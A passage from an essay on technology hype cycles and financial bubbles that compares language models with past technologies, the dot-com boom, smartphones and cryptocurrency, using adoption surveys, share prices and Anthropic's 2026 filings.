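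*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined three hyped technologies, internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". Internet telephony comes closest to the standard hype cycle. In June 2002, *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* (Fenn, 2002) listed it among the "long-time trough residents" that were finally moving up through real use, and it is now an ordinary way to make a call. Gene therapy fared much worse. Jesse Gelsinger, a teenage volunteer, died in an American trial in 1999, and US regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. High-temperature superconductors, which need far less cooling than earlier superconductors to carry electricity without resistance, caused a sensation after their discovery in 1986. People talked of loss-free power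 grids and levitating trains, but nearly forty years later the materials still had mainly specialized uses.

Van Lente and his coauthors attribute some of the difference to how hopes for a project and hopes for its field affect each other. The 1999 death was a disaster for one trial and a serious setback for the field, but doctors could still reasonably hope that replacing a faulty gene would one day cure somebody. A field without a similar long-term hope may find it harder to survive a failure.

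### What gets counted, and what drops out

Shi and Herniman note that researchers have measured visibility by patents, media coverage and online searches. According to The Irish Times, Gartner itself considers stock market activity, media citations and the questions its clients ask. These measures may not rise and fall together, since early adopters follow technical publications and later ones follow the general press. A technology might therefore be past its peak among engineers when newspapers are only starting to cover it.

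A falling count of searches or news articles may mean that a technology failed or that it succeeded completely, because people stop searching for a service they use every day and newspapers stop writing about it. Raw counts are also unreliable because archives grow. If an archive has 100 articles about a technology among 10,000 in one year, and 150 among 30,000 a few years later, the count has risen by half even though the share of coverage has fallen by half. Investment is an imperfect measure too, because it depends on interest rates and on what else investors could buy.

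The names of technologies also change. Gartner (2024) dropped "operational AI systems" from its 2024 AI chart because "AI engineering" had absorbed it. Anyone tracking technologies by name would record a disappearance, although engineers presumably carried on with much the same work. Tracking by name also misses changes when the technology changes but its name doesn't, as has happened several times with "artificial intelligence".

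A place on the slope of enlightenment is not a secure sign of recovery either. Cloud AI services, which let companies rent AI tools over the internet, were one of the two entries that Gartner moved backwards in 2024. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that they fell from the slope to the bottom of the trough. A researcher who stopped collecting charts in 2023 would have counted them as recovering.

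The most serious problem is that failed technologies drop out of sight. Gartner's 2018 guide to the charts includes the label "obsolete before plateau", as the technology writer David Gerard points out, but an entry that Gartner drops leaves no mark on the next year's chart. Gerard quotes an explanation of why the curve seems so convincing: people remember their past predictions as better than they were, and they remember successful technologies more easily because they live among them. On The Economist's figures, 50 technologies out of 100 fell into the trough, and 20 of those recovered. Those 20 are in daily use, and many people can recall their awkward early years. Hardly anyone thinks about the other 30, so recovery looks more common than it is.

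Counts can also overstate failure because they end too soon. Any technology still in the trough when the data end counts as a failure, but some of these will recover later. With a few more decades of records, The Economist's figure of six in ten would probably fall, though nobody can say by how much.

The cases are also not independent. Fenn reported that unusually many technologies were in the trough in 2002, and attributed this to the surge of new products during the investment boom of the late 1990s. If twenty technologies enter the trough together because investors have run out of money, they should count as closer to one observation than to twenty.

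### Which innovations produced financial bubbles

Share prices avoid some of these problems because they were recorded at the time for other reasons, but they measure only what buyers would pay for a company. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch used share prices to study why some innovations set off financial speculation and others did not.

Goldfarb and Kirsch explain their method with racehorses. Even if every Triple Crown winner ate more oats than vegetables, we couldn't conclude that oats help horses win without knowing what the losers ate. Most books on bubbles have the same problem because they examine only bubbles. Goldfarb and Kirsch instead studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not speculation had followed, drawn from a list that economists had compiled for a different purpose. They read newspapers from the time to find out what investors believed,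 and where no share index existed, they sometimes built one from old price listings. They then finalized their explanation and tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

Goldfarb and Kirsch distinguish a boom and bust, which is any large rise and fall in prices, from a bubble, in which investors were also foolish. Radio had one of the most dramatic booms and busts. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. They found that, allowing for dividends, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when the company earned most of its money from television. Meanwhile, the share of American households with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% by 1940.

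Goldfarb and Kirsch found no boom and bust for other important innovations, such as polyester and the laser, and no speculation at all around insulin, although it transformed the lives of children with diabetes. The telephone is harder to classify. Bell shares sold for $50 in mid-1879 and for $600 within months of a settlement with the company's main rival. Later in the 1880s they doubled, halved and partly recovered during litigation over Bell's patents. Goldfarb and Kirsch could not determine whether the early buyers were foolish or had recognized that the company's largest problem was gone.

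In Goldfarb and Kirsch's account, four conditions made a bubble more likely: uncertainty about who would profit from the invention, companies that depended almost entirely on it, a story that persuaded many people at once, and inexperienced investors who could easily buy in. Their best example is Charles Brush's electric arc lighting. Brush astonished people in Cleveland when he lit a public square in 1879. Local businessmen financed his company privately and mostly kept their shares, and no bubble followed. In London, small investors could trade shares on a stock exchange that gave them two weeks to pay. A company that arrived in 1882 to sell Brush's system there became part of a speculative boom in electrical shares, which collapsed that May. Parliament then restricted the industry, encouraged by the gas companies, and Goldfarb and Kirsch say London stayed dark well into the 1890s while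 Paris and New York had electric light.

The lamps were the same, so the quality of the technology can't explain the difference. But Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many new investors came in and a story accompanied it, and they then list new investors and stories among the causes of bubbles, so that part of the finding is partly true by definition. It would be safer to ask whether the same conditions predict booms and busts of any kind.

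*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* found bubbles in 73% of 51 major innovations from between 1825 and 2000. It counts any rapid rise and subsequent fall in the share price of the company that commercialized the innovation as a bubble, whether or not investors were foolish. The method also requires a share price, and several of the innovations Goldfarb and Kirsch studied had no suitable shares for the public to buy. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, more visible to the public, or more useful as more people adopted it. Language models would be likely candidates for a large bubble by those criteria, but such a bubble would not show whether the product was any good.

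### Artificial intelligence before language models

AI has gone through enthusiasm and disappointment more than once. On July 7, 1958, the US Navy and Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, showed reporters the perceptron, a simple learning program running on an IBM computer. It learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts. The New York Times wrote the next day that the Navy expected the machine to be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A version that could read and write was supposed to take about a year and cost $100,000.

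A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book of proofs about what such a machine cannot do. The standard example is a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the output should be yes only when exactly one input is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. To output yes for either input alone, the machine needs *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. To output no when both are 0, it needs *t* ≥ 0. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*, so the machine also outputs yes when both inputs are 1. Training cannot fix this. Adding a second layer of units would solve the problem, but in 1969 researchers had no widely known way to train one.

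Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. His report, published in 1973, found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, sequences to consider, so a method that works on a toy problem may be hopeless on a real one. Government support for AI in Britain shrank to a few universities. American military funding for open-ended AI research fell at around the same time, partly because of disappointment and partly because Congress had decided in 1969 that the Defense Department should pay only for research with a direct military purpose.

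Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The best-known one checked orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation to make sure each computer shipped with the right parts. Estimates of the company's savings from it by 1986 range from $25 million to $40 million a year. In 1982, Japan began a ten-year national program to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and Britain and the United States responded with their own programs.

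Minsky and Roger Schank warned of a coming "AI winter" at the field's main American conference in 1984. Three years later, the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these programs collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose machines could run them too. Customers had also found that the rules were expensive to keep up to date and that the programs failed badly on unforeseen cases. The Japanese program ended in 1992 well short of its boldest aims.

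Histories of AI usually describe two summers and two winters, with the winters in the 1970s and from the late 1980s. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, disputes this in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a doctoral thesis based on historical documents and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. Galanos argues that hype moves from one social group to another more than it fades, often when people rename existing techniques. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an article published that year by the historian Thomas Haigh, went further and argued that AI kept growing as a field through the 1970s, despite grant cuts in one country.

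The years around 2000 also fit poorly into the pattern of AI summers and winters. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) asks whether they contained a forgotten wave of AI. In a widely read 2001 article, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and two colleagues imagined programs that would arrange a mother's medical appointments by reading web pages written for machines. This was an AI project, though it wasn't called one, in a period that most accounts treat as a winter or leave out.

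The objection is a good one, but it can be taken too far. Companies did close after 1987, and for a while some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in funding applications. The seasons describe the term's reputation reasonably well, but they are a poor description of technical progress. In 1986, just before the second winter began, researchers popularized an effective way to train neural networks with several layers. Language models are still networks of this kind, with many more layers and billions of weights.

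So whether AI "recovered" depends on which technology the word refers to. Neural networks did, most visibly after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That was more than half a century after the Navy's demonstration, far longer than the decade or two that Linden and Fenn allow for a slow technology. Expert systems never recovered as an industry, although businesses still run plenty of rule-based software. An investor who bought shares in a maker of specialized AI computers in 1985 because AI would be enormously important was right about AI, but might never have got the money back.

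### The dot-com boom

Netscape, which made an early web browser, first sold its shares to the public on August 9, 1995. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, closed that day at 1,005 and peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe the story that drove the rise as "get big fast", the belief that an internet company should lose money to win customers and worry about profit later. Most people could see that the internet was useful, and many of those buying the shares were already customers.

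The dot-com crash was not obvious when it began. The New Statesman (2024) recalled that a week after the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000, a New York Times headline described the index as bouncing back. By September 23, 2002, the Nasdaq had lost nearly 77% and stood at 1,185. An index of 400 internet companies fell faster, losing 80% in nine months.

Use of the internet grew throughout. The other figures below come from the US Census Bureau, Amazon's accounts and Pew's surveys.

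| Measure | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,132 (March 10) | 1,185 (September 23) |
| Online retail sales in the US | about $28 billion | about $45 billion |
| Amazon's sales | $2.8 billion | $3.9 billion |
| US adults who used the internet | about half | about six in ten |

Internet share prices were at the bottom of a deep trough in 2002, but internet use was still rising steadily, as it did for years before and after. People who say that the internet "went through the hype cycle" usually combine these two curves, taking the fall from share prices and the recovery from use.

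Investors had to wait much longer than users. An investment that loses 77% of its value has to gain about 335% to recover. The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* notes that the Nasdaq stayed below its old peak for 15 years, and Goldfarb and Kirsch add that, after inflation, it did not recover until January 2018. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% before it became one of the largest companies in the world.

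Even the index makes the recovery look better than it was for many shareholders, because failed companies drop out of it, just as failed technologies drop out of Gartner's charts. The online toy shop eToys had revenues of $30 million in 1999, as much as the Toys "R" Us chain took in a single day. Yet in February 2000, investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. Its shares then fell from $86 to nine cents, and the company shut down in March 2001. Its founder had said that traditional toy shops were finished. Toys "R" Us did eventually go bankrupt after losing customers to Amazon and Walmart, but eToys had closed well over a decade earlier, so its shareholders did not benefit.

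Some of the wasted money bought things that lasted. Several telephone companies failed after laying fiber-optic cable that hardly anyone needed yet, and The Daily Star credits those cables with making Netflix and YouTube possible. *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of a history of financial bubbles, lists three ways a bubble can be useful, one of which is paying for projects that investors would otherwise refuse. A bubble can also set a technology back, as the London lighting bubble did.

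### Predicting from a history of hype

Some people argue that AI will recover if it stumbles because the internet did, while others argue that it will crash because the internet crashed after a boom. Both arguments treat one part of one case as a general rule. The histories of gene therapy and expert systems would support different predictions from the internet's, and the history of insulin would support yet another.

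Counts across many technologies are a better starting point than individual examples. The Economist estimates that a technology that was once exciting and is now out of fashion has about a four in ten chance of coming back, if you know nothing else about it. Usually you know more. Many entries on Gartner's charts were prototypes, or labels for trends that never became products. Language models already have an enormous number of regular users, so the record of those earlier entries is probably too pessimistic a guide to whether people will keep using language models.

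Heavy use of a technology is much less reassuring to investors, since the internet had plenty of users when its share prices began to crash in March 2000. But a boom in share prices doesn't reliably predict a crash either. In the United States, industries whose shares had risen sharply did about as well as the rest of the market, on average, over the next two years. Many kept rising, and histories of bubbles seldom mention them. Goldfarb and Kirsch say that a bubble may fail to form even when all four of their conditions are present.

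A forecast therefore has to specify what will rise or fall, and by when. In March 2000 an enthusiast and a skeptic could both have been right, the enthusiast by predicting that most of the country would be shopping online within ten or fifteen years, and the skeptic by predicting that internet shares were about to lose most of their value.

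## Comparisons with the smartphone and cryptocurrency, checked against use and money

In July 2020 Manuel Araoz, a programmer who had co-founded a blockchain company, published a blog post titled "OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin". GPT-3 had written the post, as Araoz revealed at the end, and the experiments it described him running on a Bitcoin forum had never happened. He had given the model the biography from his website, the title, some tags and a short summary, and had tried fewer than ten times before he got a version that sounded enough like him. The comparison with Bitcoin that made the post famous came from Araoz himself, in the title he supplied.

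Other people soon repeated the claim. CryptoSlate's *The biggest thing since Bitcoin?* reported that "many say" this about GPT-3, then cited Araoz. a16z's *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from a venture capital firm that invests in both cryptocurrency and AI, included the post in a list of examples that the presenter called cherry-picked. ArnoldIT's *An Experiment with OpenAI Text Generator* (2020) called the comparison "a bit off the mark", because blockchain had taken off slowly while GPT-3 already imitated human writing better than any earlier AI. The comparison with cryptocurrency was a compliment in 2020, and perhaps too modest a one, but people who make it now usually mean it as an insult.

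Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much". In the same message, he thanked people for their compliments and said he expected AI to change the world, but warned that GPT-3 had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes (Mind Matters, 2020). In June 2023 he called AI "wildly overhyped in the short term" (Fortune, 2023). In January 2025 he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, after posts by OpenAI employees helped start a rumor that the company had built AGI (Fortune, 2025). These warnings are weak evidence against the technology, since he kept promising something better later. They may also help OpenAI commercially, because a launch disappoints fewer people if they expect less.

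The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The case for GPT-3* (2020), wrote that the model gave computers the kind of facility with words that they had long had with numbers. Synced (2020) described a list of applications that included a spreadsheet function, a recipe creator and a writer of comedy sketches. Most people could judge GPT-3 only from such demonstrations, because OpenAI limited access to a private test. Max Woolf, whom Willison (2020) quoted, found 30–40% of GPT-3's comic tweets usable, compared with 5–10% for its predecessor, GPT-2. But he thought that the 60–70% that were unusable ruled the model out for a commercial product.

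In *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, the researcher Delip Rao noticed that he and many colleagues had used the word "hype" to temper expectations. He asked whether GPT-3 was really hype or just widely discussed.

### The people who doubted the iPhone

The Hustle's *MFM #94*, the notes to a 2020 podcast, reports that Shaan Puri, one of the presenters, expected AI to be the next great shift after computers, the internet and smartphones. People arguing with skeptics usually use the smartphone comparison more narrowly, to point out how wrong the early critics of the iPhone were.

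The best-known critic of the iPhone is Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, who said in 2007 that there was "no chance" of it winning significant market share. The phone cost $500 even with a contract and had no keyboard for business email. People who cite his mistake argue that experienced people dismissed the smartphone because of faults in an early version, that later versions removed those faults, and that critics of language models are repeating the error. If they are right, the models' faults should disappear and nearly everyone should end up using the models.

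Ballmer's complaints were reasonable at the time, but he was wrong about later iPhones. Apple cut the price by $200 about two months after the launch, and in July 2008 it opened the App Store, which gave people many of their reasons to own an iPhone. Woolf's failure rate has a similar history, since programmers now give language models tasks that would take a person hours. The best argument for the smartphone comparison is that a critic can describe a product accurately and still make a bad forecast.

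But people remember Ballmer because the iPhone succeeded. Critics also dismissed Amazon's Fire Phone in 2014, and within months Amazon took a charge of $170 million, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers. Nobody quotes those critics. Early ridicule is informative only if successful products attract more or less of it than failures do. Suppose that four in ten new products succeed, and that experts scoff at 70% of the eventual successes and 80% of the eventual failures. The share of successes among the products they scoffed at is then

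0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

which is slightly worse than the 40% you would have guessed without asking the experts. The numbers are invented, but no one who cites Ballmer offers real ones.

The smartphone's history is also less encouraging for investors than for users. Ballmer said he would rather have Microsoft's software on 60–80% of phones than on the 2 or 3% he thought Apple might get. Google took that position with Android. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion the next year. Someone who foresaw in 2007 that almost everyone would carry a smartphone could still have lost money on Nokia or BlackBerry.

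### When upgrades look small

Others use the smartphone to make nearly the opposite point. In August 2025 Altman compared the new GPT-5 to the iPhone's Retina display, the sharper screen Apple introduced in 2010. Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review replied that the analogy was apt, though perhaps not in the way he intended. Huckins thought GPT-5, like a sharper screen, made the product more pleasant to use but fell well short of the transformation Altman had been promising.

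Phones reached a stage where upgrades became hard to notice. Apple doubled the iPhone's screen from 163 to 326 pixels per inch between 2007 and 2010, but had reached only about 460 by 2025. Worldwide smartphone shipments peaked at nearly 1.5 billion a year in 2016 and 2017 but had fallen below 1.2 billion by 2023, largely because people kept their phones longer. If language models are at the same stage, we would expect customers to settle for older or cheaper models and sales to level off, even if people keep using them every day.

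The measured ability of large language models has not leveled off, which makes it hard to call them a mature product. The length of the tasks that the best model finishes half the time has grown by a factor of 240 in about three years. A phone that got 20% faster every year would be only 73% faster after three years. Task length and phone speed are different quantities, and a model that can finish tasks 240 times as long isn't 240 times as intelligent.

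Someone who asks a chatbot short questions may still see little change. If a new model raises the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 99%, a person who asks five questions a day gets a wrong answer about every twenty days instead of every four, which is easy to miss. A programmer whose task needs fifty correct steps in a row would see the success rate rise from about 8% to about 60%. Huckins's comparison may therefore describe many people's experience of a new release quite well, even when it is wrong about the technology.

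The sales figures mostly count against it too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. The company's price cuts do fit a maturing market. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. But price cuts alone don't show that progress has stopped, since computer makers cut prices for decades while their machines improved fast.

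### Cryptocurrency as a warning

Molly White, who recorded cryptocurrency frauds and failures on the website Web3 Is Going Just Great, wrote in 2024 that she felt much the same about AI as about blockchains. She thought both did poorly at much of what people used them for, and that neither could do what its creators promised it eventually would. White found language models handy for proofreading and small programming jobs, but she mainly questioned whether such benefits were worth the drawbacks. David Gerard, another longtime critic of cryptocurrency, has since started a site called Pivot to AI. Their comparison depends on the two technologies sharing promoters, attracting speculative money, and lacking established uses.

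Some people, companies and investors have been involved in both cryptocurrency and AI. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, began by mining cryptocurrency with similar chips. A promoter's record is a good reason to discount his promises, but it's a poor way to judge the products he backs. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was later convicted of fraud, invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in 2022, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

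Large language models attract speculation as cryptocurrency does, but from investors rather than users. Most people who buy a cryptocurrency hope to sell it for more, so holders gain by persuading others to buy. ChatGPT subscribers can't resell the answers they get and gain nothing when others subscribe. They will probably cancel if the answers stop being worth the monthly fee. Shareholders in AI companies are closer to the position of coin holders, although the value of a share in a company with customers doesn't depend only on finding another buyer.

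People have been looking for everyday uses for cryptocurrency since 2009. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and offered citizens $30 of it, but stopped requiring businesses to accept it in 2025 after an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who had ever invested in, traded or used a cryptocurrency was 16% in 2021 and 17% in 2024. Defenders point to stablecoins, whose issuers promise to keep them worth a dollar. People use these to send money across borders, which is a real but narrow use. By contrast, millions of people were using language models for homework, email and programming before anyone had shown how the companies behind them would make a profit.

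Unlike cryptocurrency, language models have spread beyond a committed minority of users. White's doubt about what the models would one day be able to do now looks mistaken, given their record since then in programming and mathematics, but her question about costs is still open.

Comparing large language models to cryptocurrency does not clearly imply that they will fail. Bitcoin fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to less than $16,000 a year later, when many people said it was finished, but it passed $126,000 in October 2025.

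### How fast each one spread

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run a national US survey of generative AI use every quarter since August 2024, as they explain in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. The table compares a figure from their work in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* with Pew's figures for smartphones and cryptocurrency. The May 2026 figure comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* The ChatGPT customer numbers are OpenAI's, collected by the website aifrontier.

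| | Generative AI | Smartphone | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from | ChatGPT, November 2022 | iPhone, June 2007 | Bitcoin, January 2009 |
| Early adoption in the US | 45% of people aged 18–64 after two years | 35% of adults after four years (May 2011) | 16% of adults had ever held or used any after nearly 13 years (September 2021) |
| Later adoption | 62% (May 2026) | about 90% (2023) | 17% (February 2024) |
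| Paying customers | about 50 million ChatGPT subscribers among 900 million weekly users (February 2026) | almost every owner | buyers pay for coins, seldom for a service |
| Price swings | Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, and later set new records | Apple's shares fell about 60% between December 2007 and January 2009, and later recovered | Bitcoin: about $69,000 (November 2021), under $16,000 (November 2022), over $126,000 (October 2025) |
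| Measured improvement | Tasks finished half the time: 4 minutes (2023), 16 hours (2026) | iPhone screen, pixels per inch: 163 (2007), 326 (2010), about 460 (2025) | Bitcoin's main network: roughly seven payments a second at most, little changed in a decade |

Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that 20% of people used the internet two years after its mass-market launch, and that 20% used a personal computer after three years. By this count, generative AI spread faster than either.

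The size of the lead depends on several choices of method. In their earlier working paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming put use in late 2024 at nearly 40% and said that people had taken up generative AI at work about as fast as they once took up the personal computer. In the published version, they put use in the same period at 45% and said that use at work had spread faster than the computer did.

The starting date matters even more. Smartphones existed before the iPhone, and people outside the laboratories could use language models before ChatGPT. Counted from GPT-3 in 2020, language models took about four years to reach 40%, and their lead over the smartphone nearly disappears.

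Generative AI also needed no new equipment. IBM's first personal computer cost $1,565 in 1981 without a monitor, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free within a minute. The comparison therefore reflects the spread of phones and the internet as well as the appeal of AI. Other free websites might be a fairer comparison, although hardly any became part of so many people's work so quickly.

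Use is also broad but rather shallow. The Stanford researchers report that nearly 90% of users use the tools every week but only a quarter use them every day. So about 15% of people use generative AI daily, whereas nearly all smartphone owners use their phones daily. About one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for a subscription. This pattern is unlike cryptocurrency's but does not yet match the smartphone's.

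### One company's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outsiders could compare the talk about AI with one leading company's finances. Its third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Nolan writes that Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity rented on expensive short contracts. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

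The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as investors valued the company more highly, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), such charges made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of the year. A reader who saw only the net loss could easily conclude that the business was collapsing.

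Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and AP reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. Revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year, so if sales stopped growing, the coming year's commitments would use up all of it. Revenue over the next four quarters would be about $87 billion if it grew by 10% a quarter, and about $195 billion if it kept growing by 47% a quarter. Quarterly growth had just slowed from 144% to 47%, so none of these cases is easy to rule out. Anthropic does have time to adjust, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale.

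Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Spread evenly over five years, that is $1.7 trillion a year, or 25 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Gartner warned that if providers keep spending at their present pace, more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs, in which owners record assets as worth less than they paid.

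### Whether there has been a trough

Gartner put generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023 and just past it in 2024. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that it was in the trough of disillusionment by 2025, and that Gartner had found only 43% of organizations said their data was ready for AI. DigitalToday reported that applications such as coding assistants and video generators were already climbing the slope of enlightenment on Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI, although none of the chart's 30 technologies had reached the plateau. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) calls language models the most mature of these technologies and says that virtual assistants and applications should reach the plateau "soon".

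The earlier positions are for generative AI as a whole, while the 2026 chart divides it into separate technologies, so they don't track the same thing along the curve. Even so, three years from peak to slope would be quick compared with Linden and Fenn's estimate of five to eight years for a normal technology to complete the whole curve.

A trough in behavior would mean fewer users, lower revenue and canceled orders. In 2025, the year Gartner placed generative AI in the trough, American use kept rising, from 45% in late 2024 to nearly 55% in August 2025, according to figures aifrontier took from Bick, Blandin and Deming. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then grew roughly twelvefold in a year. Gartner expects worldwide AI spending to reach $2.7 trillion in 2026, 49.5% more than in 2025 (Kitson, 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*).

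The best evidence for a trough comes from inside companies. In 2025, a widely repeated report said 95% of company AI pilots had failed. Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype* notes that Gartner had expected more than 80% of companies to have generative AI in production by 2026. In a later survey, Gartner found that only 22% of organizations had successfully spread AI across several business units or put it first in their planning. A company that only gives its programmers a coding assistant can meet the first standard but fail the second. About 11% of respondents had no idea what their own department had spent on AI in 2025.

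Companies have had more difficulty with agents. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 17% of organizations had deployed them and more than 60% expected to do so within two years, but it expected companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. By Gartner's account, companies' worries had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and repay their cost. This is a kind of disillusionment, but it is far from Linden and Fenn's description of a technology that fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted.

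Surveys of use at work are less clear than the revenue figures. The Stanford researchers note that Gallup and the Bick team both found work use rising toward 50% of workers, while Hartley and colleagues found a decline. More surveys showing a decline would strengthen the case that the trough of disillusionment had reached ordinary users. For now, the disillusionment seems to be mainly among managers who were disappointed by one project and are often paying for another.

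### A bubble in something useful

Investors have expected a crash for much of this time. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, lists occasions for alarm, including each trillion dollars that Nvidia added to its market value, DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable Chinese model in early 2025, and Altman's admission that year that there was a bubble. Share prices eventually rose to new records each time. The title comes from Dan Greenhaus, an investment strategist, responding to a sharp fall in CoreWeave's shares in October 2026. Greenhaus didn't think CoreWeave's trouble meant the boom was ending, but he expected rising interest rates to expose the more speculative companies.

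Past false alarms are poor evidence of safety, because warnings issued well before a crash look wrong until it comes. The warnings have also become more specific. In September 2026, the research firm Capital Economics gave its "best guess" that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) argued that readers should watch what investors do with their own money, because many were moving it to protect themselves. In mid-November, Minevich's *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026) declared that the gold rush as people had known it was over.

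That same week Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first share sale, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even though US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors were evidently still willing to pay for this company in a weak market. But a good first day is little guide to later ones. Shares in the toy seller eToys nearly quadrupled on their first day, and the company later failed.

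Both sides in this argument sometimes assume that a crash would show the technology to be worthless. A standard formula for the value of a share shows why it wouldn't. If a company pays *D* per share next year, its payments grow at a rate *g* forever, and investors require a return *r*, then the share is worth

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

With *D* = $1, *r* = 10% and *g* = 8%, the price is $50. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5%, the price falls to $20, a 60% loss, even though no customer has left and the payments are still rising. A high price depends heavily on growth many years away, which nobody can observe, so a small change in the forecast can cause a crash.

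Something similar happened with the smartphone. Apple's shares lost about 60% between the end of 2007 and January 2009, mostly because of the financial crisis. Meanwhile, annual iPhone sales rose from 11.6 million in Apple's 2008 financial year to 20.7 million in 2009. Apple's shareholders later recovered their money many times over, but those of BlackBerry, another smartphone maker, never did.

But a crash in AI shares would still affect users. Most people use chatbots for free, and investors' money helps pay for that. If it became scarce, companies might raise prices, restrict free versions or train new models more slowly. Existing models would still work, and data centers might be sold cheaply. A programmer who uses an agent every day would probably keep paying for it.

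### How people describe AI when asked

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from people who, unlike commentators, were not trying to win an argument. They surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month for 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants gave the best metaphor for how AI works by completing a sentence that began "AI is like", then explained their choice. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used a program to group these by meaning, then merged the groups into 20.

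The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 0.5% called AI a thief. Neither the smartphone nor cryptocurrency was a category. One participant compared AI to the time "when smartphones took over" and expected it to make everyone lazier and less capable. Another called it a "tech fad" that would have a few useful applications. The researchers counted both among the 5% who described AI as a force that would shape the future. Such answers were rare partly because the question asked how AI works, not what would become of it.

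Cheng and colleagues also measured attitudes that people did not state directly. To score how human a metaphor made AI seem, they used a language model to compare how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" with how likely "it" would be:

*A* = log( *P*(he or she) / *P*(it) )

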